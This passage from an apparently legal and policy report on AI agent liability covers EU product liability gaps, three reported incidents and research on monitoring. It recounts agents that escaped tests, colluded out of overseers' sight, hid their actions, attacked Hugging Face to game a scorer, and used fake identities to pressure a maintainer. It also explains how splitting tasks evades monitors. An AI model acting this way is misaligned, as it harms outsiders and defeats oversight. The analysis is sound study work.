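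An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and most countries were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws less than four months before the deadline. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Austria still had no government bill before its parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People injured in countries without a new law may have to rely on the old one at first.

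The national laws will also differ somewhat. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) compares national drafts and laws. Most of them let a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not. An AI company could well want this defence if its agent did something that no existing test would have revealed.

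### The firm's $40,000

None of this helps the defrauded firm, for two reasons. The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings, and the firm is a company. It also covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

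The firm's loss is what lawyers call pure economic loss, because it did not result from any kind of damage the directive covers. A retired teacher who sent $40,000 of her own savings to the same fraudster could not use the directive either, even though she is a natural person. But she could claim for financial losses that followed from covered damage, such as wages lost after an injury or the cost of recovering family photographs that a defective agent had deleted.

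The exclusion is a serious gap for agents, which people often use to handle money and business records. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by their AI agents. The directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability, but only for the kinds of damage it covers, so it does not stop a bank from doing this.

In Europe, as in California, the firm therefore has to rely on older law. It can sue the fraudster for fraud, or a careless company, such as the payment provider or the office-assistant company, for negligence. The directive leaves these national claims intact, but its rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to them, so the firm may struggle to get the logs it needs.

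The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among companies in a supply chain. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," though the existing directive already covers that case. A new law would help the defrauded firm only if it covered financial losses suffered by businesses, and it would still have to specify which of several companies should pay when none of their products was defective.

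## Three incidents of 2025 and 2026

Investigators have published detailed accounts of three incidents in which AI agents attacked, or tried to attack, outsiders' computer systems. Safeguards or test boundaries failed in all three, but the incidents differed greatly in how the parties divided the work and in who knew what it was for.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation that relied on Claude Code, a program that lets its Claude model carry out computing tasks. In its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the company said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a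 small number of cases.

The attackers were in the same position as the fraudster who runs his own orchestrator. They built a framework around Claude Code that kept track of the operation, split it into jobs such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of the model. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from studying a target to breaking in. Most of the other software was free tools that professional security testers use.

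Much of this work looks the same when it is lawful. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points, and the attackers told Claude that it was helping with such a test. The operation was a crime because the targets had not agreed to it, but a request to scan a network does not show whether the owner has given permission.

Only the attackers knew the plan. Each copy of Claude had its own job and a false explanation of what the job was for. The targets could watch their own networks, but a bank could not tell that the same people were attacking a chemical manufacturer. Anthropic had the requests on its servers, but they were spread across sessions and mixed in with the work of its other customers.

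Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. By its account, it detected the attackers because they kept the operation going for so long, a pattern not visible in any single request. Its investigators then spent ten days connecting evidence from separate sessions and determining the operation's extent. They closed accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

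The investigators closed each suspicious account when they found it and kept investigating. Leaving the first account open to learn more would have put the targets at risk, but if the investigators had closed it and stopped there, the group could have moved its work to other accounts before anyone knew which organisations to warn. Their approach was a reasonable compromise, though it may have alerted the attackers to the investigation.

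Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical traces that other security teams would need to check its account. The company also had a commercial reason to look vigilant. But it admitted that some of the break-ins succeeded before it stopped them, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

The operation is easy to attribute to the attackers, who chose the targets, gave the orders and approved the important steps. A court could therefore treat Claude's work as theirs, either because they directed or controlled it or through innocent agency. But this is of little use to the targets, because a state-sponsored group is unlikely to appear in an American court or pay damages.

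Anthropic would be easier to sue, but a claim against it would be harder to win. It did not encourage the attacks, and it closed the accounts when it found out, so it did more than *Cox* would require of an internet provider. The main question in a negligence claim would be whether a reasonable model provider would have put the evidence together sooner. The answer depends partly on how often monitoring catches misuse split across sessions, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

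### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was its own agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

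OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, could hack. The agents were working on a set of problems called ExploitGym, a few of them so hard that the people who wrote them suspected they might be impossible. OpenAI supplied the models, ran the agents and set the task, so it was the model provider, the orchestrator and the user.

The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the company publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, however, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion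 before OpenAI did.

The attack also involved other companies' systems. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states described them in a letter to OpenAI dated 3 August, drawing on Hugging Face's technical report and press coverage. The agents took over a machine on an outside infrastructure provider's network and used it as a base for the attack. They also found four logins online and used them to enter four other services. The letter does not name the provider or the services. Each could have seen at most a small part of the attack, and a service that receives a valid login usually has little reason to suspect that someone other than the account's owner is using it.

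OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the week from 7 to 13 July. As Forlini reports, they found that 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[BIG], acted as an orchestrator, although nobody at OpenAI had given it that job. It often assigned the others to hide what they had done.

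The attorneys general wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own test. But three weeks later, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. METR found that the most common reason agents gave for joining in was curiosity about the scorer.

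Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack on Hugging Face. Staff had ordered a test, and the agents developed the plan to attack. An offence that requires intent would therefore be very hard to prove against OpenAI, even though the company ran every agent involved. In the espionage campaign, by contrast, a court could look for intent among the people who gave the orders.

OpenAI had the evidence, and METR was able to reconstruct what happened from about 1,300 agent transcripts, including records of the agents' reasoning. But according to press reports that the attorneys general quoted, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at the same time, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

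The collective-knowledge rule from the Bank of New England case might not help much, because it combines facts that different employees have noticed. If no employee read a log, there may be no knowledge to combine. Failing to read the log or build a monitor to check it might still be careless.

### The states' response

The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents in eleven categories and not to punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. Taken literally, this request would also have stopped OpenAI from learning what its models could do before releasing them.

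Alabama followed up with a subpoena, an order to hand over information, under its law against deceptive trade practices. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains sixteen requests, including that OpenAI identify every network, website, service, account and device involved in the intrusion in any way, and produce documents showing all losses anyone suffered as a result. The subpoena cites Hugging Face's report as it stood on 19 August, so more than a month after the attack, the state was still trying to establish who the parties were.

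California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100," placeholder names that let the state add other defendants later. The case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, was filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. It has not asked for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

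The state makes two main claims. It argues that OpenAI's testing of dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. It also argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about how safe its testing was. Both claims concern what OpenAI's own people did and said, so the state doesn't have to prove that the agents' actions count as OpenAI's.

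The California Attorney General rejects the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." Foreseeability matters because AB 316 still lets OpenAI argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out of the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. A court would probably care a good deal about which it was, because a company that ignores a warning has consciously accepted a risk, while missing one may only reflect poor monitoring.

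The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc lists earlier cases involving RubyGems, a repository of software code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI. Some of these incidents came to light only after the Hugging Face attack, so the number is weaker evidence of foreseeability than it seems. The court will need to know how many OpenAI knew about before July.

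OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The comparison could help OpenAI show that it was no less careful than its competitors, but it could also help the state, because a danger that every major laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

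California argues that governments and businesses that use the internet should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That argument is persuasive for Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and no warning of it. It is weaker for a service that leaves working logins where anyone can find them, because ordinary criminals could use those too.

The state has also had trouble getting evidence. It says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. OpenAI holds the whole record, which makes the truth easier to establish only if it hands that record over. If an attorney general with legal powers cannot easily get the records, a small company that suffered the same kind of attack would probably do worse.

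### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been giving agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and some had started targeting real people and organisations instead.

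In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, investigated, and found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI was both the user and the orchestrator, since it set the challenge and ran the agents. Anthropic made the model. GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was in effect a tool provider. AISI had the record of every run, but it relied on general security monitoring and had nothing designed to watch the test in progress. The agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The maintainer could see only the proposed change and the messages urging its acceptance, but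 that turned out to be enough.

Some of the activity also connected runs that AISI had set up separately. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and followed them. Monitoring a single run would have shown an agent using an account it had not created, but not where the account came from.

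The incident was possible because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It did both to find out what the models could do at their most capable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this account and adds that AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber testing.

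AISI made the decision about internet access, which mattered most because agents confined to the simulated network could not have contacted anyone outside. Anthropic was partly responsible for the missing filters, because AISI could switch them off only with the permission that developers give it as a trusted testing partner. The filters might have blocked the malicious code, but a friendly message from a fake account contains nothing that a filter for hacking would obviously catch.

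AISI's results suggest that the settings were only part of the explanation. It tested seven models in 122 runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. If open internet access and missing filters had been enough, the other models should have misbehaved more often. The comparison is rough, because weaker models may have been unable to do the same things, and most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one long effort by a single agent.

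AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, it set up the task incorrectly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond what the test allowed. No one had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. AISI said it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

AISI was therefore relying on Anthropic's training to keep the agent away from outsiders. Anthropic let AISI switch off the filters, presumably relying on AISI to contain the test. This resembles the mismatched units in the hospital's oxygen order. Each organisation had a reasonable explanation for its own choice, but neither had made sure that the other was providing the protection it had itself given up.

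The two organisations later accepted responsibility for different parts of the problem. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected. This is the right standard for evaluators because they run such tests to find out how a model will behave, so they cannot rely on good behaviour to keep the tests safe.

Anthropic's position changed over the same period. In August, it called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, it was describing the model's own behaviour as severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

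One possible defence of the model is that it believed everyone it met was part of the simulation. AISI's researchers investigated this by recreating the test in simulated form. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

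A human defendant's honest mistake about whether the victims were real could affect his guilt. The model's beliefs have no such legal effect, but they are evidence about the product. Under the component-parts rule, a model that attacks people it can identify as real is a strong candidate for a defective part. Anthropic could reply that it normally supplies the model with filters and that AISI had removed them.

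Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on 30 July, a few days before AISI published its account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models, again with their filters deliberately off, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. An injured person would have a fairly simple negligence claim over a mistake like that. AISI's decision, by contrast, was deliberate, so a court would have to ask whether it was reasonable at the time. AISI says the risk was acceptable with earlier models, but that it did not reconsider the question quickly enough as models improved.

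### Who held the plan

The spies hid their plan from the company whose model carried it out. OpenAI filled nearly every role in its incident, but the plan arose among its agents without any employee knowing. Neither AISI nor Anthropic planned an attack, but a combination of two settings and a badly behaved model exposed the maintainer to one.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI test |
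|---|---|---|---|
| Who performed the steps | Claude, on the attackers' orders | OpenAI's agents, partly through other companies' systems | Mostly Mythos 5, running in AISI's test |
| Who could see the whole | The attackers, and Anthropic once it compared sessions | OpenAI, if it had read its own records | AISI, if it had watched the runs |
| Who could have stopped it | The attackers and Anthropic; each target could protect itself | OpenAI, and to some extent the services its agents entered | AISI; Anthropic, by keeping the filters on; the maintainer, who did |
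| Whose act it was | The attackers' | Probably OpenAI's, though no court has decided | Probably AISI's, with a separate question about Anthropic's model |

Attribution works best for the espionage campaign because it combines the scattered steps and assigns them all to the people who intended the result. But those people are out of reach, so anyone who wants to prevent the next campaign has to look to the model provider.

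Attribution adds very little in OpenAI's case because no other company could plausibly claim that the agents were working for it. The dispute is over how carefully OpenAI ran its test. Even when one party performs every role, nobody in it may notice what is happening. Hugging Face discovered the attack by monitoring its own systems, and it did not need to know who the intruder was.

In AISI's case, attribution alone would give an incomplete answer. AISI ran the agent and chose to connect it to the internet, so the agent's steps would most naturally be attributed to AISI. But if only AISI were responsible, Anthropic would have less reason to fix a model that behaved worse than the others under the same conditions. Holding only Anthropic responsible would give AISI less reason to contain the next model it tests.

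## Experiments on what each party's monitor can see

Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign by comparing sessions, because no single request showed the pattern. Many automatic safety checks are local monitors, which examine one step or one session at a time. A cross-session monitor compares many sessions or accounts before judging any of them. Researchers have recently tested how much this difference matters. They usually report a monitor's recall (the share of harmful cases it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags).

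### Harmless pieces and a harmful whole

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, explain mathematically how a monitor can judge every step correctly and still miss the attack. Their notation fits the invoice fraud. Call the four pieces x₁ (the name of the person who pays the firm's bills), x₂ (the letter), x₃ (the email) and x₄ (the transfer), and write C(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) for what they add up to. Each company sees its piece through a view, v, which may leave out important facts. The function h is 1 for anything harmful and 0 for anything harmless. The fraud is "locally benign" if

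h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every piece, but h(C(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄)) = 1.

The view matters most in the third step, where h(v(x₃)) is 0 only because the email provider cannot tell that the notice is false.

A local monitor might catch the fraud anyway, because a harmless-looking piece can still be unusual. It fails completely only if the pieces also look like ordinary traffic. Hu and Wang measure this with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between attack pieces and ordinary pieces in how often they fall into any category a monitor could define. For example, if 5% of false notices and 3% of honest ones contain the word "urgent," the distance is at least 0.02. If the distance is no more than ε for every piece, then any monitor that sees only one piece must satisfy

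recall − false-positive rate ≤ ε.

This follows because the pieces a monitor flags form a category. The monitor's recall is the share of attack pieces that fall in that category, and its false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pieces that do.

Suppose ε is 0.02 and the email provider is willing to flag 1% of honest notices. It will then catch at most 3% of the false ones, and a more capable model will not raise that limit. If all four companies did the same and any one alarm stopped the job, together they would catch at most 12% of the frauds and stop up to 4% of honest jobs.

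To test this, Hu and Wang used groups of agents whose three outputs combined into a program that steals login details. They kept the finished program the same and varied how much evidence of it remained in each piece. They also tested a trained detector that comes with AgentDojo, a published test of agent security. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random attack piece as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 when the pieces contained traces of the attack, and about 0.5 when they looked ordinary. Dividing a task therefore defeats a local monitor only if it also removes the evidence from each piece.

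A high score on a benchmark may not show that a monitor can recognise harm at all. Hu and Wang scored 0.94 on R-Judge, another published test, with a program that looked only at the length of each record. The program's score fell to chance when they made the attacks the same length as the harmless records.

### Seeing all the pieces

One might expect a monitor that sees every piece to solve the problem. Hu and Wang ran the attack 50 times on each of four models, with the monitors set to flag about 5% of harmless runs. When the pieces looked ordinary, the attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and local monitors made no difference. The results for one of the models show how little a wider view helped by itself:

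| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 0 |
| All the pieces, still encoded | 0 |
| All the pieces and standard decoding tools | 0 |
| All the pieces and a language model trying to reconstruct the program | 6 |
| All the pieces, read by a trained detector | 10 |
| The assembled program, decoded | 50 |

The monitor in the last row was given the encoding method in advance, so Hu and Wang treat its result as an upper limit, not as a defence anyone could use today.

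The invoice fraud would be harder still to detect. A decoded program shows what it does, so a monitor that reads it can recognise theft. But a monitor with all four pieces of the fraud still could not tell it from a genuine change of bank. Hu and Wang found that a monitor trained only on harmless traffic scored 0.874 on average at recognising assembled malicious code. A strict version scored 0.406, worse than guessing, on a harmful instruction written in plain language. Experiments with code probably overstate how well monitors would catch a fraud made of letters and payments.

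### Actions without context

A monitor can also have too little information about a step's purpose. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or finding stored passwords. They tested nine models as agents and four as monitors. The monitors received either the agent's commands alone or the commands with the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning.

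With the extra context, the monitors caught 77% of the harmful tasks on average. When they saw only the commands, they caught about 65% on average across all pairings of agent and monitor, even after the researchers excluded tasks that the agent immediately refused. One task was to copy a user's pictures to another folder so that someone could steal them later. A monitor with the context flagged it, but a monitor that saw only the commands did not, since anyone making a backup might use the same commands.

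Tian and colleagues also gave monitors a wider view by having them summarise each interaction and then judge the summaries together, which improved detection by up to 13%.

More context can also mislead a monitor. One agent tried to overheat a computer's processor and shut the machine down. A monitor that saw the agent's reasoning mistook this for a legitimate test, but it flagged the same commands when it saw them without the reasoning. An attacker can supply false context, as the spies did when they told Claude it was helping with an authorised security test.

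These percentages cover only harmful tasks, so they do not measure how many honest users the monitors would have flagged. The monitors were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. However, even a better model could not distinguish a backup from a theft if it saw only the commands and they were identical.

### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker spreads one task over many accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. The harmful tasks were hacking exercises from published benchmarks. An orchestrator model knew the whole task, while copies of a stronger model did the work and each saw only a part. The standard monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, which judged one conversation at a time. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly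 all the attacks that divided a task within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over several accounts.

The orchestrating model could not solve any of the hardest exercises by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with help from the stronger model. This matters for causation because the provider of an unusually capable model may be supplying an ability that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere, whereas any rival of a search company could have given the same answer.

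Brown and colleagues then built a cross-session monitor that works in four stages:

1. The standard monitor scores each request from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it is.
2. Another program groups the request with earlier ones that have a similar meaning, whichever accounts they came from.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and adds up the highest scores.
4. If a request is suspicious enough, or its group's total passes a set level, a language model reads it alongside the related requests and decides whether to refuse it.

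Few requests get as far as the last stage, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The monitor avoids Hu and Wang's limit because it examines a group of requests instead of one. But it still needs weak traces of harm in the individual pieces. If every piece scored the same as an ordinary request, the third stage would have nothing useful to add up.

To test the monitor, the researchers hid 50 attack tasks among harmless conversations from coding agents and web assistants. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by either 10 to 1 or 100 to 1, and the researchers repeated the test five times with a new sample of harmless traffic each time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. This scoring rule may be why the standard monitor did much better here than in the earlier comparison.

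| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-session | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-session | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With the larger amount of harmless traffic, the cross-session monitor could also reach 85% recall while refusing something in 4.30% of harmless conversations. At the same recall, the standard monitor refused something in 9.01% of them.

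The cross-session monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, the paper's measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. If a warning comes after the firm has paid, it can only help the firm try to get the money back. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that even monitors it rated highly overall were poor at identifying when a divided task became harmful.

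Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. This is a serious limit, because a real provider may have thousands of harmless conversations for every harmful one. The harmless traffic was also fairly easy to tell from hacking. Including many honest security specialists, whose requests can look just like an attacker's, would have made the test harder. Six people who could see the monitor's internal scores spent two months attacking it. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence and complete part of a task.

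More encouragingly, the monitor in the same exercise also caught repeated jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules), because attackers reused similar versions across accounts.

Another experiment supports combining sessions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The detector that checked each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that checked the most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72%. Magnet, which keeps a list of what each user has obtained and compares it with the components of known attacks, caught 75%. Magnet cannot recognise an attack that no expert has described in advance, and the test assumed that each attacker used only one account.

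### The arithmetic of false alarms

Because frauds are rare, a provider's monitor with good recall can still flag far more honest sessions than fraudulent ones. In the earlier invented example, 100 of a million requests for letters about changed bank details are for frauds. If each request is one session, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate will flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest sessions.

| Recall | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
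|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 9,999 | About 0.2% |
| 80% | 80 | 9,999 | About 0.8% |

The better monitor catches four times as many frauds, but more than 99% of its alarms are still false. For at least half of its alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about one in 12,500 honest sessions (0.008%). Brown and colleagues report false-positive rates hundreds of times higher for their monitor.

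Test results can hide this problem if harmful cases are much more common in the test than in real life. On Isak and Dressman's balanced test set, about 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct. If half of their 336 scenarios were harmless, Magnet raised about six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At the same rate, the million sessions would produce roughly 35,700 false alarms for 75 frauds caught, so only about 0.2% of the alarms would be correct. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the share of correct alarms would still be far below 95% if the true false-alarm rate were several times lower.

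An alarm like this is weak grounds for closing an account, but it may justify a second check. Reviewing each of the better monitor's 10,079 alarms for five minutes would take a person 840 hours. If a second automatic check kept all 80 frauds and dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 100 false alarms would remain, which human reviewers could manage. The fourth stage of Brown and colleagues' monitor is a check of this kind. In practice, such a check would probably dismiss fewer false alarms, because an honest letter that triggers a false alarm in one monitor may well trigger one in another.

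### The privacy cost

A provider can compare sessions only if it keeps them or has access to them. Many businesses with confidential records buy access to models on "zero data retention" terms, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has generally required customers who use its most capable models to let it keep this data for 30 days, even if they previously had zero data retention. The reason given in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automatic systems flag, and a log records each time they do.

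Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report predicting that the data-logging rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success," especially if competitors did not follow. The provider bears the cost of better monitoring, while much of the benefit goes to third parties such as the defrauded firm. Competition could therefore lead providers to keep less data than would be best for everyone.

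Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor customers without reading their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions. The records either stay on the customer's systems or are stored on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected risk, unless the customer chooses to share more.

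Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage and warnings go directly to them. Anthropic is introducing it in phases from autumn 2026.

Sending the warning to the customer makes sense if the customer is the honest office-assistant company, which can look up the user and ask for proof. It would be useless if the customer were the fraudster, but both companies limit this risk by offering these terms only to eligible organisations. For other users of its programming interface, OpenAI's default is generally to keep records of their activity for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

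Separate storage may also weaken the monitoring. Brown and colleagues' monitor compares similar requests from different accounts, which is harder to do if each customer holds its own records under its own keys.

Comparing accounts also affects the privacy of people who have done nothing suspicious. When the monitor escalates a request, the language model also reads related conversations from other accounts, so it could review an honest supplier's letter because a fraudster wrote a similar one. Automatic review is less intrusive than having an employee read the letter, but the supplier would probably still want to know about it.

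Some monitors also need to know who their users are. Magnet adds up what one user has obtained, so it works only if the provider can link that user's sessions. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the cross-account study, suggests making throwaway accounts harder to open, for example through stronger identity or payment checks. Such checks would also discourage fraudsters who have never been caught, but they would burden honest users who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

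### What each party could catch

Monitors with a wide view did best in these experiments, and the orchestrator is closest to having that view. An honest office-assistant company could therefore run a monitor with far more context than any of its suppliers could. This would not help if the user split the job between two assistants or if the fraudster ran the orchestrator.

Brown and colleagues' results apply most directly to the model provider, which can compare accounts but sees only what customers send to its own models.

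Hu and Wang's limit affects tool providers most, since each usually sees one kind of step. They could still compare activity across their own customers. An email provider might notice one account announcing new bank details for 40 suppliers, and a payment provider might notice a new account receiving money from many firms that used to pay someone else. Such monitors would need less context than a model provider's because the pattern is in the number of messages or payments. These experiments did not test them.

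All such comparisons depend on repetition. A fraudster who runs the scheme 100 times leaves 100 similar letters with the model provider and 100 similar transfers with the payment provider. If he runs it once, each provider has only one ordinary letter or transfer and nothing to compare it with. Cross-session monitors are therefore better suited to stopping large operations than to protecting a firm from a single false invoice.

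These experiments don't cover actions split between companies. Brown and colleagues compared accounts at what was in effect a single provider, and Isak and Dressman leave attacks that use several providers' models to future work. The records are also spread across companies. According to OpenAI's documentation, once a model provider's system sends data to an outside tool, the tool provider's own retention policy applies. The model provider might keep the letter for 30 days while the search company deletes the query after one day. By the time the firm discovers the fraud, an investigator might be unable to reconstruct the steps even after asking all four companies for their records.

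Pooling the records as they arrive would close part of this gap, but it would also let one monitor follow honest customers from their searches to their emails and payments. The pooled records would still not show whether the supplier had changed banks. Somebody would have to ask the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the letter.

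## Proposals for who should detect and refuse

Calling the supplier would expose the invoice fraud, but none of the four companies clearly has a duty to do so. Writers on AI agents disagree about who should, partly because they often fail to separate three duties that could fall on different parties.

The duty to detect means looking for signs that ordinary steps add up to harm. The duty to refuse means declining a step, or holding it until somebody has checked it. The duty to pay means compensating whoever was harmed. In the invoice fraud, a model provider might notice a suspicious run of letters, a payment provider might hold the money, and an insurer might cover the firm's loss. Yao draws part of this distinction when he writes that insurance deals with who pays, while his framework deals with who is responsible and why.

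It is unfair to make a party refuse harmful requests it cannot recognise, and pointless to make a party look for harmful requests if it can neither refuse them nor warn anyone. A duty to pay works less directly, by giving a party a financial reason to detect and refuse, and it helps only if the party is able to do both.

### The least-cost avoider

Many of the proposals rely, openly or not, on the idea that the law should give the duty to prevent a harm to the party that can prevent it most cheaply. In the economics of law, this party is called the least-cost avoider. Gabison and Xian take the idea from a 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed.

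Suppose again that 100 of a million requests for letters about changed bank details are for frauds, each of which would cost a firm $40,000, and that a $20 call to the supplier always exposes a fraud if there is one. Calling about every request would cost $20 million and prevent only $4 million in losses. But if a model provider's monitor flagged 10,079 requests, including 80 of the frauds, calling only about those would cost about $202,000 and prevent $3.2 million in losses.

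In this example, the least burdensome arrangement is for the model provider to narrow down the requests and for the office-assistant company to look up its user, hold the letter and make the call. If the fraudster runs the orchestrator, the model provider would have to refuse the request or make the call itself.

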